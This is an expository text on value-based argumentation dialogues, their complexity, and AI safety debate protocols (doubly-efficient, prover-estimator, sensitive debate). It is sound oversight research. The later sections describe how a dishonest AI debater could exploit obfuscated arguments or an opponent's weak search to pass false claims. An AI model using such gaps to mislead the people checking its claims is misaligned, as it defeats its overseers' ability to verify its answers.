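The first stage removes conflicts among the desired arguments. The opponent names a desired argument that successfully attacks another desired argument. The proponent must then rank the value of each argument attacked by the named argument above the named argument's own value. If this would create a cycle in the value ordering, the proponent has no legal reply and loses. Two desired arguments that attack each other and promote the same value therefore cannot be reconciled, because no value ranks above itself.

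In the second stage, the opponent looks outside the desired group for an argument that successfully attacks something the proponent has played and that nothing the proponent has played successfully attacks. The proponent has four possible replies:

- W1: add an optional argument that definitely attacks the objection and does not conflict with anything already played.
- W2: rank the value of an argument under attack above the value of the objection.
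- W3: add an optional argument that attacks the objection successfully but not definitely, and rank its value above the objection's. The new argument must not conflict with anything already played.
- W4: add an optional argument that does conflict with something already played, along with the preferences that make those conflicts fail and its attack on the objection definite.

Bench-Capon and colleagues recommend trying the replies in this order to leave the proponent as much freedom as possible. A new argument exposes the proponent to new attackers, and a new preference, which they regard as the greater commitment, restricts every later reply. W1 adds only an argument, W2 adds only a preference, W3 adds both, and W4 usually requires several preferences at once.

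This order can only be advice, because a proponent who had to use W1 whenever possible could lose a defensible claim. Suppose the desired argument promotes health and its only attacker promotes privacy. An optional privacy argument attacks the attacker, but another privacy argument refutes the optional one and is itself unrefuted. Using W1 here loses, while ranking health above privacy wins at once. Bench-Capon and colleagues allow backtracking after a bad choice, and their completeness proof treats all four replies as open.

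### The dialogue in the hospital ward

In the ward-camera example, suppose the only desired argument is a, the health argument for fitting cameras, and all the others are optional. The dialogue begins with no preferences. The opponent plays b, the privacy argument against recording patients. The only argument that attacks b is c, the argument about the cost of night staff, which promotes money. Since nobody has ranked money against privacy, c does not definitely attack b, and W1 is unavailable. The proponent uses W2 instead and commits to health over privacy. The attack by b on a now fails, and since a has no other attackers, the proponent wins.

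The result is a certificate with two parts, the argument a and the preference H ≻ P. Three of the six possible judges hold that preference, and all three accept a. The certificate leaves out a fourth judge, who ranks money first, then privacy, then health, and accepts a because she lets c defeat b. The proponent could have covered her by using W3 instead, playing c and committing to money over privacy. But that would have left out the judge who ranks health, then privacy, then money, and who accepts a whether or not c is played. No single preference covers all four judges who accept the cameras. Holding a certificate's preference is therefore sufficient for accepting the claim, but not necessary.

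Preferences from the first stage are different, since no judge can accept all the desired arguments without them. Suppose the proponent wants to keep both a and b. The opponent points out that b attacks a, so the proponent has to rank health above privacy. In the second stage, the opponent attacks b with c. Nothing attacks c, so the proponent has to rank privacy above money. The dialogue ends with the ranking health, privacy, money, and only a judge with that ranking accepts both a and b.

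Bench-Capon and colleagues give a larger abstract example with five values, in which the proponent needs all four replies. The opponent attacks with an argument j, and the proponent dismisses it by ranking another value above j's. Later the proponent needs j to defeat a different objection, and brings it in with W4 by naming two more preferences. By the end, the named preferences leave only three of the 120 possible orderings of the five values. An opponent who raises enough objections can force the proponent to be very specific about whom the position suits.

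### Coleman and Christie on the insulin

Their most detailed example returns to Hal, who takes Carla's insulin to save his life. This version has twelve arguments and separates Hal's life and wealth from Carla's. Suppose first that both have money. The desired arguments are that Hal should take the insulin to save his life, that he should compensate Carla to protect hers, that Hal has money, and that Carla has money.

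The opponent objects that taking the insulin would cost Carla money, and the proponent ranks Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation would cost Hal money, and the proponent ranks Carla's life above Hal's wealth. No objections remain. Hal and Carla can agree on this solution if both accept that each person's life matters more than the other's wealth.

Now suppose Hal has no money. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman holds that Hal must not take insulin he cannot pay for, while George Christie holds that he may. The dialogue for Coleman ends with Carla's life ranked above Hal's wealth, and the one for Christie with Hal's life ranked above Carla's wealth. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that the two men disagree about whose interests to favour.

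The dialogues do not establish this. A judge who ranks both lives above both people's wealth holds both named preferences. The two positions differ because Coleman's includes the claim that Carla has no money and Christie's includes the claim that she has some. Both claims were optional, so each proponent used the one that suited their case. The two claims also attack each other and share the value "truth", so they form a cycle within a single value, which the framework is supposed to exclude.

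If the facts are settled beforehand and Carla has no money, the natural reply left to Christie is to rank Hal's life above Carla's, which produces the disagreement that Bench-Capon and colleagues describe. Anyone using the dialogue to learn about values should therefore settle the facts first. Otherwise, a debater may win by choosing facts, even though the certificate seems to depend only on preferences.

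### The theorem and its proof

For the first stage, Bench-Capon and colleagues prove two properties:

- Soundness: if the proponent wins, the desired arguments are conflict-free under the ordering that the proponent has named.
- Completeness: if the desired arguments are conflict-free under at least one ordering, there is a dialogue that the proponent wins.

The proof collects every preference needed to make the attacks among the desired arguments fail. For example, if y attacks x and both are desired, the value of x must rank above the value of y. The desired set is conflict-free under an ordering exactly when the ordering contains all of these preferences. The proponent names only these preferences in this stage, so the replies cannot create a cycle if a suitable ordering exists. Each reply also permanently rules out one of the opponent's possible objections, so the stage must end.

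For the second stage, they state corresponding properties for desired arguments that do not attack one another:

- Soundness: if the proponent wins, the arguments played form a position, and it is self-defending under the ordering that the proponent has named.
- Completeness: if a position exists, there is a dialogue that the proponent wins.

The soundness proof first shows that none of the four replies introduces a conflict. W1 and W3 add only arguments that are compatible with the rest, W2 adds no argument, and W4 includes the preferences that remove the conflicts it would otherwise cause. The proof then uses the fact that the opponent has no move left at the end, which means that the proponent's arguments successfully attack every argument that successfully attacks them. The proponent's arguments are therefore self-defending.

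The completeness proof starts with a smallest possible position and a smallest ordering under which that position defends itself. The next step is to argue that the proponent can always reply with an argument from that position or a preference from that ordering. Since both are finite, the dialogue must eventually reach the whole position and end in a win.

A combined dialogue runs the first stage until no conflicts remain among the desired arguments, then moves to the second. Bench-Capon and colleagues derive its soundness and completeness from the results for each stage.

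All of this assumes that the opponent can play any argument in the framework. In *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014), the players instead build the framework as they talk, by contributing rules, assumptions and grounds for rejecting assumptions. A successful dialogue shows that the claim is acceptable given what the two players have said. Ordinary debates are more like this, so a debater can change the result by withholding an argument.

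### Which judges the theorem covers

The soundness result applies to the ordering the proponent named, which may be partial. In an earlier technical report of the same work, Bench-Capon and colleagues state that conflict-freeness and self-defence are both relative to an ordering that may leave values unranked. The theorem therefore covers a judge who holds exactly the preferences the proponent named, plus any that follow by transitivity, and who lets every attack succeed unless those preferences block it. It does not automatically cover judges who also hold other preferences.

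Suppose argument x promotes value A, argument y promotes value B, and the two arguments attack each other. The proponent wants x accepted. The opponent could object only with y, but x successfully attacks y because nobody has ranked A and B. The opponent therefore has no legal move, and the proponent wins at once with an empty ordering. Every judge agrees with an empty ordering, but a judge who ranks B above A accepts y and rejects x.

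The same thing can happen in the ward. If the proponent lists both a and c as desired, the opponent has no move because c already attacks b, and the proponent wins without naming a preference. The two judges who rank privacy first still reject a. Adding c to the list therefore makes a certificate that was accurate for three judges appear to apply to all six.

In both of these examples, at least one judge with a complete ordering accepts the claim, but the theorem does not guarantee this. In the undecided-judge example from the previous section, y and z attack x, u attacks y, and w attacks z. Arguments x, z and u promote A, while y and w promote B. Suppose the proponent desires x, u and w. These arguments do not attack one another, and with nothing ranked, u and w successfully attack y and z. The proponent wins at once, and the theorem correctly certifies a position under the empty ordering.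 But no judge who ranks A and B accepts x, so winning the dialogue does not guarantee that some judge with a complete ordering accepts the claim.

The completeness result has a different problem, which appears if x is the only desired argument and the rest are optional. By the paper's definition, x, u and w still form a position, because they defend themselves under the empty ordering. The theorem therefore implies that the proponent can win. But there are only two ways for the dialogue to begin:

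- If the opponent plays y, the proponent can dismiss it or answer it with u. Either reply requires ranking A above B. The opponent then plays z, and w can no longer defeat it.
- If the opponent plays z, the proponent has to answer with w and rank B above A. The opponent then plays y, and u can no longer defeat it.

The proponent loses both times, so a position exists even though no dialogue for it ends in a win. The completeness proof fails to cover this case because it assumes that any preference the proponent has to name belongs to the smallest ordering that supports the position. Here that ordering is empty, but every available reply requires the proponent to name a preference. Bench-Capon and colleagues do not apply this framework to the dialogue, so the counterexample is an inference from their definitions.

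Allowing only complete orderings in the definition of a position repairs completeness for the original rules but breaks soundness. With a complete ordering every successful attack is definite, so the judge already holds every preference that the proponent needs. But the proponent still wins for x, u and w together when no complete ordering supports them. If the definition also allows partial orderings, the original rules are sound but not complete.

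Even a dialogue about a single desired argument can mislead if the opponent plays badly. Suppose x in the example has two more attackers, s, which promotes A, and t, which promotes B. Let u also attack s, and let w also attack t. If the opponent plays s and then t, the proponent can answer with u and w without naming any preference, because u promotes the same value as s, and w the same value as t. Since u and w also answer y and z, the proponent wins. The opponent would have won by starting with y. One won dialogue therefore does not prove that any judge with a complete ordering accepts the claim, whereas one won discussion in Caminada's game without values proves that the claim belongs to a self-defending set.

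### Starting from what is known about the judge

If a record already establishes some of the judge's preferences, the dialogue can start with that record instead of an empty ordering, and no reply may contradict it. Bench-Capon and colleagues do not prove a theorem about this modified dialogue, so the results that follow are inferences from their definitions.

The original form of soundness still holds. The second stage of the combined dialogue already starts with the preferences from the first, and the proof requires only that the desired arguments are conflict-free at that point, so preferences from a record can be used instead. If the proponent wins, the arguments played are self-defending under the recorded and newly named preferences together.

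The rules must check for contradictions with everything the record implies, including preferences that follow by transitivity. If the record ranks privacy above money and money above health, a debater arguing for ward cameras may not rank health above privacy, even though the record never compares the two directly. If the record itself contains a cycle, no judge is admissible, so the dialogue cannot begin. Starting it would risk declaring that all admissible judges accept the claim when there are none.

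However, starting from the record gives no guarantee about the admissible judges. If the record contains nothing about A and B, the proponent can still win for x, u and w, even though no admissible judge accepts x. This happens because the opponent must stay silent whenever the proponent has a successful answer to an objection, even if the answer succeeds only because nobody has ranked the values.

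Two changes to the rules solve this problem. The opponent may play any successful attacker that the proponent's arguments do not definitely attack. The proponent may also reply by pointing to an argument already in play that attacks the objection and ranking its value above the objection's. In the example with x, u and w, the opponent can now play y, and the proponent has to rank A above B. The opponent then plays z and wins.

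With these changes, a win implies that every judge who agrees with both the record and the named preferences accepts all the arguments the proponent has played. To see why, take any such judge with a complete ordering:

- Conflicts among the proponent's arguments already fail under the preferences stated so far, and her further preferences cannot revive them.
- Any attack that succeeds for her also succeeded under the stated preferences, so the opponent could have raised it.
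- Since the opponent has no moves left, the proponent's arguments definitely attack every such attacker, and her further preferences cannot undo those attacks.

The proponent's arguments are therefore self-defending for this judge. If no cycle of attacks consists entirely of arguments with the same value, she has exactly one preferred extension, and it contains all of the proponent's arguments. At least one such judge exists because any ordering without a cycle can be extended to a complete one, so the amended dialogue has a some-judge guarantee.

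The dialogue is also complete for acceptance by some judge, provided the proponent has not designated any arguments as rejected. Suppose an admissible judge accepts all the desired arguments. The proponent can then win by playing only arguments she accepts and naming only preferences she holds. If an objection fails for her, the proponent states the preference that makes it fail. If it succeeds, she must accept some argument that defeats it, and the proponent can play that argument or point to it. Each reply adds an argument or a preference, and there are finitely many of both, so the opponent eventually runs out of moves. No published source states this amended theorem, and it rests on the short proof given here.

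Suppose the record in the ward shows only that privacy ranks above money. The opponent plays b against the cameras, and c cannot defeat it. The proponent can still win by ranking health above privacy, which leaves one of the three admissible judges. This win is legitimate, but it relies on a judge the proponent chose. We learn little about the actual judge from it unless someone checks whether she ranks health above privacy.

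If the record already ranks health above privacy, the opponent has no objection to a, and the proponent wins without naming anything new. Every admissible judge then agrees with every preference in the certificate and so accepts a. This suggests obtaining an every-judge guarantee by using the amended dialogue and forbidding the proponent to add preferences to the record. A win then certifies acceptance by every admissible judge, if there are any.

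But this stricter game is not complete. In the earlier cycle, where p attacks q, q attacks r and r attacks p, both possible judges accept r, but each needs a different defence of it. The judge who ranks A first accepts p, which defends r against q, while the judge who ranks B first dismisses q's attack. A proponent who may not add a preference can give neither defence, because the game requires one that works for both judges.

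Andrews, San Mauro and Spoerl (2026), in *Tenability and Weak Semantics*, study a similar distinction in frameworks without values. In their example, Miss Scarlett denies being at the scene of a crime. One witness says she left the library by the west exit, and another says she left by the east exit at the same time. She can reply to each witness, but her two replies contradict each other. Her denial fails under the standard definitions because no consistent set of arguments answers both witnesses. Andrews and colleagues call it tenable because the two accusations also contradict each other, so a consistent accuser can make only one of them, and she can then give the matching reply. Similarly, no single judge holds two incompatible value orderings. The defence can therefore change from judge to judge if the question is whether every judge accepts the claim, but not if they must all be given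 the same explanation.

An earlier game described by Bench-Capon lets the opponent choose the value ordering, so the defence can vary. When a line of argument is going badly, the opponent can declare a preference that makes one of the attacks in that line fail, but must then respect that preference for the rest of the game. The proponent can win only if the claim holds under every ordering, since otherwise the opponent can pick one that defeats it. Bench-Capon only sketches this game and does not prove it sound or complete.

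One of its rules also blocks the faulty defence of x. Once a line of argument has moved from one value to another, neither player may return to the first. The proponent therefore cannot answer y, which promotes B, with u, which promotes A as x does. If A ranks higher, y does not defeat x anyway, and if B ranks higher, u cannot defeat y. So u defends x only for a judge who leaves the two values unranked.

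## The cost of checking one judge, some judge or every judge

Whichever side chooses the value ordering, somebody has to find one that works, and finding it can take far longer than checking it. Bench-Capon and colleagues work out the cost of three questions about a claim:

- Does a judge with a known complete ordering accept it? The method described earlier answers this in linear time, in proportion to the size of the framework.
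- Does at least one admissible judge accept it? This is NP-complete.
- Does every admissible judge accept it? This is coNP-complete.

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that anyone can check quickly. For the some-judge question, the certificate is a complete ordering under which the judge accepts the claim. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. For the every-judge question, the certificate is a complete ordering under which the judge rejects the claim.

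"Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in its class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every ordering would work but is slow, because twenty values have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings.

### Turning a logic puzzle into a question about judges

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that the some-judge question is NP-complete by translating a standard hard problem, 3-SAT, into it. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three alternatives, such as "x or y or not z". The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

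The translation has three parts:

- Each variable becomes a ring of four arguments, in which p attacks q, q attacks r, r attacks s, and s attacks p. Arguments p and r promote one value, which stands for "true", and q and s promote another, which stands for "false". A judge who ranks the "true" value higher accepts p and r, and a judge with the opposite ranking accepts q and s.
- Each clause becomes an argument that attacks a final argument, Φ. The clause arguments and Φ all promote one further value, so no ranking can protect Φ from them.
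- If a clause contains a variable, that variable's p attacks the clause argument. If the clause contains the variable's negation, its q does.

Suppose some assignment satisfies the formula. Take a judge who ranks each pair of values to match the assignment and ranks the value of Φ last. Every clause has a true alternative, so for each clause argument she accepts an argument that defeats it, and she therefore accepts Φ. Conversely, a judge who accepts Φ must accept an attacker of every clause argument. She never accepts both p and q from the same ring, so her choices give a consistent assignment that satisfies the formula. Therefore, at least one judge accepts Φ exactly when the formula has a solution.

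Adding one more argument, t, turns this into a proof about every judge. t promotes the same value as Φ, and its only attacker is Φ. A judge accepts t exactly when she rejects Φ, so every judge accepts t exactly when the formula has no solution.

Both proofs start from an empty record, so knowing some of the judge's preferences may help in a particular case but does not make the general problem easy. Even deciding whether one comparison is decisive is hard. In the ward-camera example, the comparison between privacy and money is decisive for b, the argument against recording patients, because some judge who ranks privacy higher accepts b and no judge who ranks money higher does. Bench-Capon and colleagues show that deciding this in general combines an NP-complete question with a coNP-complete one.

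### Finding a judge for a given set

Dunne and Bench-Capon, in *Identifying Audience Preferences in Legal and Social Domains*, give an algorithm called FIND AUDIENCE for when somebody supplies the full set of arguments the judge is supposed to accept. It looks for an ordering under which the judge accepts exactly that set. The running time grows with the square of the number of arguments.

In the ward, let the set be a, b and c:

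1. Every attack inside the set has to fail. Since b attacks a, health must rank above privacy. Since c attacks b, privacy must rank above money.
2. These preferences together imply that health ranks above money. They contain no cycle, so the algorithm continues.
3. Some member of the set has to defeat each argument outside it. Argument c defeats d because both promote money, and b defeats e because privacy ranks above money.

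The algorithm returns the ranking health, privacy, money, the only one under which a judge accepts exactly these three arguments. Given a, c and e instead, it returns only the preference for money over privacy. All three judges who hold that preference accept exactly those arguments.

This does not contradict NP-completeness, because a debater who wants one claim accepted does not know what else the judge will accept. Argument a belongs to 16 of the possible sets of ward arguments, and only two of those are exactly what some judge accepts. In a framework of 50 arguments, a single claim belongs to more than 560 trillion sets. Testing the claim by itself does not help. Every judge accepts c, for example, but FIND AUDIENCE fails on the set containing only c because every judge also accepts something else.

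The published algorithm has an error in its third step, but it doesn't affect the ward. The step tests each argument outside the set separately, without recording the preference that the test relies on. Suppose g and m promote value A, h and n promote value B, h attacks m, and g attacks n. Given the set of g and h, the algorithm returns an empty ordering, which would mean that every judge accepts exactly those two arguments. No judge does, because one who ranks A higher also accepts m, and one who ranks B higher also accepts n.

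Building the ordering from the top down repairs this. A value may take the next place when two conditions hold:

- Every value that must rank above it, because of an attack inside the set, already has a place.
- For each outside argument that promotes it, some attacker in the set promotes either the same value or one that already has a place.

If no remaining value qualifies, no suitable ordering exists. Placing one value never disqualifies another, so the procedure does not have to backtrack and still takes polynomial time. The repair is an inference from the definitions, not a published result.

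With a looser second condition, the same procedure can test whether a set defends itself for at least one judge, even if she accepts other arguments too. An outside attack is then also harmless if the procedure has already placed the targeted argument's value in the ordering. A debater could therefore prove that some judge accepts a claim by listing the arguments that defend it and letting others work out the ordering, though choosing those arguments is the hard part.

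Dunne and Bench-Capon intended their algorithm for people in a dispute who know which arguments they want accepted but not exactly how they rank the values. If some acceptable ordering of the values already yields the desired set, they advise the speaker to say nothing more. Otherwise, they advise adding an argument only if some judge would then accept exactly the desired arguments, or exactly those plus the new one. The opponents might stop talking at any moment, so each contribution has to leave the speaker in a satisfactory position.

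### What the debaters have to find

The complexity results suggest two simple protocols for debate. Both are inferences, since Bench-Capon and colleagues do not discuss AI systems.

For a some-judge guarantee, the proponent supplies a complete ordering. A program checks that it agrees with the record and works out in linear time what that judge accepts. In the ward, the ordering money, privacy, health proves that at least one judge accepts the cameras. For an every-judge guarantee, the opponent tries to supply an ordering under which the judge rejects the claim, and the claim stands if the opponent supplies none. The ordering privacy, health, money refutes the suggestion that every judge accepts the cameras.

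Poor search makes the some-judge protocol incomplete but the every-judge protocol unsound. In the some-judge protocol, a proponent who overlooks a suitable ordering loses a claim that should have won. The protocol remains sound because a bad certificate fails the check however clever the proponent is. In the every-judge protocol, an opponent who overlooks a counterexample lets a bad claim through, so the soundness guarantee depends on how well the opponent searches.

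Debaters with unlimited computing power, as in the original theory of debate, would always find an ordering if one existed, but real systems might not. Although NP-completeness describes the worst case and many ordinary disputes may be much easier, a proponent who helps decide which arguments enter the framework could deliberately make a counterexample hard to find. The opponent's failure to produce one would then be weak evidence of every-judge acceptance, and unless NP = coNP, there would not always be a short proof to use instead.

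The linear-time check also assumes that someone has written down all the arguments, attacks and values. The full tree of replies in a debate can be far too large to write down, and a check that takes time proportional to its size may still take too long.

### Which frameworks are easier

If the number of values has a fixed limit, trying every ordering of them takes polynomial time. Five values have only 120 orderings, however many arguments there are. Bench-Capon and colleagues observe that legal examples typically use few values compared with the number of arguments, so this method may be enough for many real disputes.

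However, having few values relative to the number of arguments does not, in theory, make the some-judge and every-judge questions easy. Dunne, in *Uncontested Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation*, reports his earlier proof that both stay hard even if the number of values is at most, say, the tenth root of the number of arguments. They also stay hard when the attacks form a tree and no value has more than three arguments. The ward example has this shape, but it is small enough to solve by hand.

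Dunne had conjectured that both questions would be easy if each value had at most two arguments, or if the number of attacks between arguments with the same value were limited. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider disproved both conjectures with a single construction in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation* (2011), and also identified several easy classes.

| Restriction on the framework | Some-judge and every-judge questions |
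|---|---|
| One argument per value | Immediate |
| Two arguments per value, and only one attack between arguments with the same value | NP-complete and coNP-complete |
| Two arguments per value, and the arguments split into two groups with no attacks inside either | Polynomial time |
| Values split into two groups, with attacks between different values only across the groups | NP-complete and coNP-complete |
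| Close to a tree when both attacks and shared values count as links | Linear time |

If each argument has a different value, a judge can protect any argument by ranking its value first. So for any given argument, at least one judge accepts it, and the judges all accept it only if nothing attacks it.

When each value has two arguments, Kim and colleagues look for a chain of replies. Their example is a city development plan with two arguments each about sustainability (a and b), economics (c and d) and traffic (e and f). To defend a against b, the proponent plays d and ranks economics above sustainability. The opponent attacks d with c, which also promotes economics. The proponent answers with f and ranks traffic above economics. The only other traffic argument, e, attacks none of the proponent's arguments, so the proponent wins.

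Kim and colleagues present this as a simplified form of the dialogue for building a position. The opponent has at most one possible reply at each turn, so a winning strategy is a single path instead of a tree. Finding that path is still NP-hard in general, but it is easy when the arguments can be split into two groups with no attacks within either group.

The linear-time result uses treewidth, a measure of how far a graph is from being a tree. Kim and colleagues link two arguments if one attacks the other or if they promote the same value, and they require the graph to have a low treewidth. Since all the arguments that share a value are linked to one another, the treewidth can stay low only if each value has few arguments. The method therefore suits disputes with many values that each come up only a few times. Trying every ordering is better suited to disputes with few values in total, and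 neither method suits a dispute with many values that each come up often. The linear-time method comes from a very general theorem, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a practical algorithm would need more work.

### When every judge has her own reason

All the admissible judges may accept a claim even if no single defence works for all of them. In the earlier cycle of p, q and r, for example, both judges accept r, but only one of them can use p to defend r against q.

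Dunne proposes a stricter standard to separate such claims from the rest. He calls an argument "uncontested" if it belongs to a set of objectively acceptable arguments that defends itself when every attack succeeds. Argument r does not qualify because it needs p to defend it against q, and not every judge accepts p. Each framework has one largest uncontested set. Checking whether a given set is uncontested is coNP-complete, even when the attacks form a tree with at most three arguments per value.

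Even when a set is uncontested, judges may rely on different defences of its arguments. One of Dunne's examples shows this, although he uses it to make a different point. Argument z attacks x, both y and u attack z, and w attacks u. Arguments x and w promote A, y promotes B, and z and u promote C. The set of x, y and w is uncontested, and y defends x against z. But a judge who ranks C first, then A, then B, dismisses y's attack on z. She accepts x only because u, which is outside the set, defeats z.

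A shared defence has to defend itself for each admissible judge separately. The largest one can be found in polynomial time. The algorithm starts with all the arguments in the framework and deletes any argument with an attacker that the record does not rule out and that no remaining argument definitely attacks. It repeats this until there is nothing left to delete. An attack is definite if the attacking argument's value is the same as its target's or the record ranks it higher.

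This procedure does not come from a published source. It is correct for three reasons, provided that no cycle of attacks lies within a single value:

- The remaining arguments answer every successful attack for every admissible judge, because a definite attack succeeds whatever else she prefers.
- They do not defeat one another. If one could defeat another, some remaining argument would definitely attack it, another would definitely attack that one, and so on until the chain looped. Values never fall along such a chain, so the whole loop would have to share one value, which the framework excludes.
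- The procedure never deletes part of a shared defence. For any attack that the record leaves open, some admissible judge ranks the attacker's value as high as the record allows, and only a definite attack can answer it for her. A shared defence must therefore already contain one.

In the ward example, the procedure leaves only c when nothing is on record, and leaves a, c and e when the record ranks money above privacy. In the cycle of p, q and r, it deletes everything, because no defence of r works for both judges.

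When a shared defence exists, a debater can find it quickly and use it as a short proof that every admissible judge accepts the claim. The coNP-complete cases must therefore involve claims whose defence varies from judge to judge. A protocol could accept claims with a shared defence immediately and rely on the opponent to search for counterexamples only to the rest.

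## What debate protocols prove when the judge is consulted as an oracle

All of these checks need a written framework of arguments and values, but the complexity theory of debate does not. It treats the judge as an oracle, and the verifier queries her whenever the verdict depends on her opinion. A debate can then reflect preferences that nobody has written down, but they are the preferences of whoever answers the queries.

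### Human judgement as a black box

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, a plan M, written in ordinary language, can put yes-or-no questions to the oracle O at any step. Besides human judgement, O can include outside sources such as a web search or a camera. A debater should be able to win for exactly those claims x on which the plan returns yes when this oracle answers its questions:

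x ∈ L ⇔ Mᴼ(x) = 1

Suppose the hospital that is considering ward cameras has records of 900 falls. It plans to ask the judge, for each fall, whether the chance of preventing it would have justified filming the patient, and to fit cameras if she says yes for more than half. Nobody needs to know how she ranks health and privacy, because her ranking already affects her answers. She can even have preferences that no ranking captures, such as accepting cameras to prevent broken hips but not bruises.

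However, treating the judge as a black box rules out some of the most powerful methods in complexity theory. The theorem IP = PSPACE shows that a single untrusted prover, with no opponent, can convince a fast verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Its proof turns logical formulas into polynomials, so that "x and y" becomes x times y, and evaluates them at numbers other than 0 and 1. A judge can say whether filming a patient is justified if he is confused (1) or not confused (0), but she has no answer if the value is 7. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that the theorem fails once computations can consult a black box.

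A result "relativises" if it still holds when all the parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The 2018 theorem about debate and PSPACE relativises because its proof only matches the debaters' alternating moves to the alternating "there is" and "for every" in a formula, so it works whether or not the judge consults an oracle before giving her verdict. This is a strong reason for using two competing debaters when the judge is a person. We can also know that the theorem applies to her without knowing her preferences.

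### Checking one step of a long plan

In doubly-efficient debate, honest debaters have only polynomial time. The simplest version assumes the judge always gives the same answer to the same question. Alice carries out the whole plan and writes down every step, Bob names one step he thinks is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

In the hospital example, Alice would list 900 predicted answers and a running total. If her conclusion is false, either a prediction is wrong or she has made a mistake in the addition. Bob points to the mistake, and the judge has to answer at most one question, about a single fall.

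The protocol also uses cross-examination, which lets the verifier and the debaters question independent copies of each debater. The copies cannot see one another's conversations, so a liar will find it harder to keep a false story consistent. With a language model, this only requires removing the earlier messages from its context. The verifier may also read only selected parts of the transcript. Under these rules, the judge answers a constant number of questions, however long the plan is. Alice can even propose the plan herself, provided that she justifies it in steps a person could check.

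### When the judge's answers vary

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also allows for noise in the judge's answers by modelling the judge as an oracle that says yes to each question with some fixed probability, independently each time. Alice claims that the plan returns yes with probability at least 2/3. At each step she states how likely a yes is, and a random number determines which answer the debate continues with. A copy of each debater contributes to that number, so neither side can control it alone. If Bob objects to one of Alice's probabilities, the debate stops, and the verifier asks people that question many times and compares the results with her figure.

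The paper's example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The review plan excludes studies with clear methodological flaws, and Alice estimates that three quarters of raters would find such a flaw in a particular study. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to her estimate.

Tiny errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose the hospital fits cameras only if the judge says yes for all 900 falls. If she is certain to say yes each time, the plan always approves the cameras. If her chance of saying yes is 99.9% each time, the plan approves them only about 41% of the time. The theorem therefore requires the plan to satisfy a Lipschitz condition, which limits how much a small change in the oracle can affect the result. For every claim x and every other oracle O′:

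|P(Mᴼ(x) = 1) − P(Mᴼ′(x) = 1)| < K × (the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of a yes to any one question)

K is at least 590 for the plan that needs 900 yeses. A plan that needs only a majority can have a much smaller K if the judge's probability of answering yes is usually well above or below one half.

When the condition holds, the protocol has completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. The number of human judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the plan. It can still be impractically large. With K = 1, the verifier has to detect an error of 1/600 in a probability, and the published protocol's constants imply about 20 million human judgements on the disputed question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras also checked the theorem in Lean, a program for verifying proofs, using different constants that they recommend trusting over the printed ones.

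### Flaws that nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires Alice to write out her entire argument, which may be far too long. Recursive debate avoids this by examining only one branch of the argument, as in the earlier dispute about counting primes. But it can fail when the debaters have limited computing power. Suppose x is the product of two enormous primes. A fast test shows that x is not prime without revealing its factors. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals, and says that no interval contains a factor of x. Bob knows that at least one does, but he can't find it without factoring x, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

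*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. The protocol first appeared in 2025, and the July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then chooses a sub-claim to pursue and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question the human judge can answer. Alice's reward grows with the error in Bob's estimates, provided she correctly identifies its direction.

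Suppose one of ten intervals contains a factor and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each interval a 90% chance of containing no factor. Any interval Alice pursues probably contains none, so Bob's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the same thing happens in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she cannot find.

This makes life harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast a little doubt on many true sub-claims at once. The protocol therefore needs her argument to be stable. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer changes with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρε. This has to hold even if the changes are coordinated. If d is the number of rounds, the main theorem then gives two results:

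- Completeness: if Alice can answer every sub-claim and her decomposition is stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness: for any strategy Alice uses, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average payoff to the share of questions she answers correctly, times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. Bob needs somewhat more computing power than Alice.

Only completeness requires stability. An honest Alice may lose if she knows no stable argument for a true claim, but a dishonest Alice gains nothing by using an unstable one. The main practical limit is the number of sub-claims in each round, q, because the bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2^(3q), which is about a billion for ten sub-claims.

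The soundness result is an average over many questions in a Stackelberg game, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that at equilibrium, under their assumptions, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, she could be wrong on nearly 5% of them, and the theorem does not limit which ones. If 4% of the questions depended on the judge's preferences, Alice could get all of those wrong.

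### One paper in four

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question, covering the same stable problems. Alice again divides her claim into sub-claims, but now states whether each one is true. Everyone has agreed in advance on a rule for combining these answers. Bob checks whether a few errors could too easily overturn the result. If so, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random and they repeat the process with it. The judge answers a single question at the end.

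The main example is a claim that counts as true if most published papers on a subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 90 papers and Alice says that 60 of them qualify. If the claim is false, at most 45 do, so at least 15 of her 60 are wrong. Bob doesn't need to know which ones are wrong, because if he picks one of the 60 at random, he has at least a 15/60, or 1/4, chance of choosing one that doesn't qualify.

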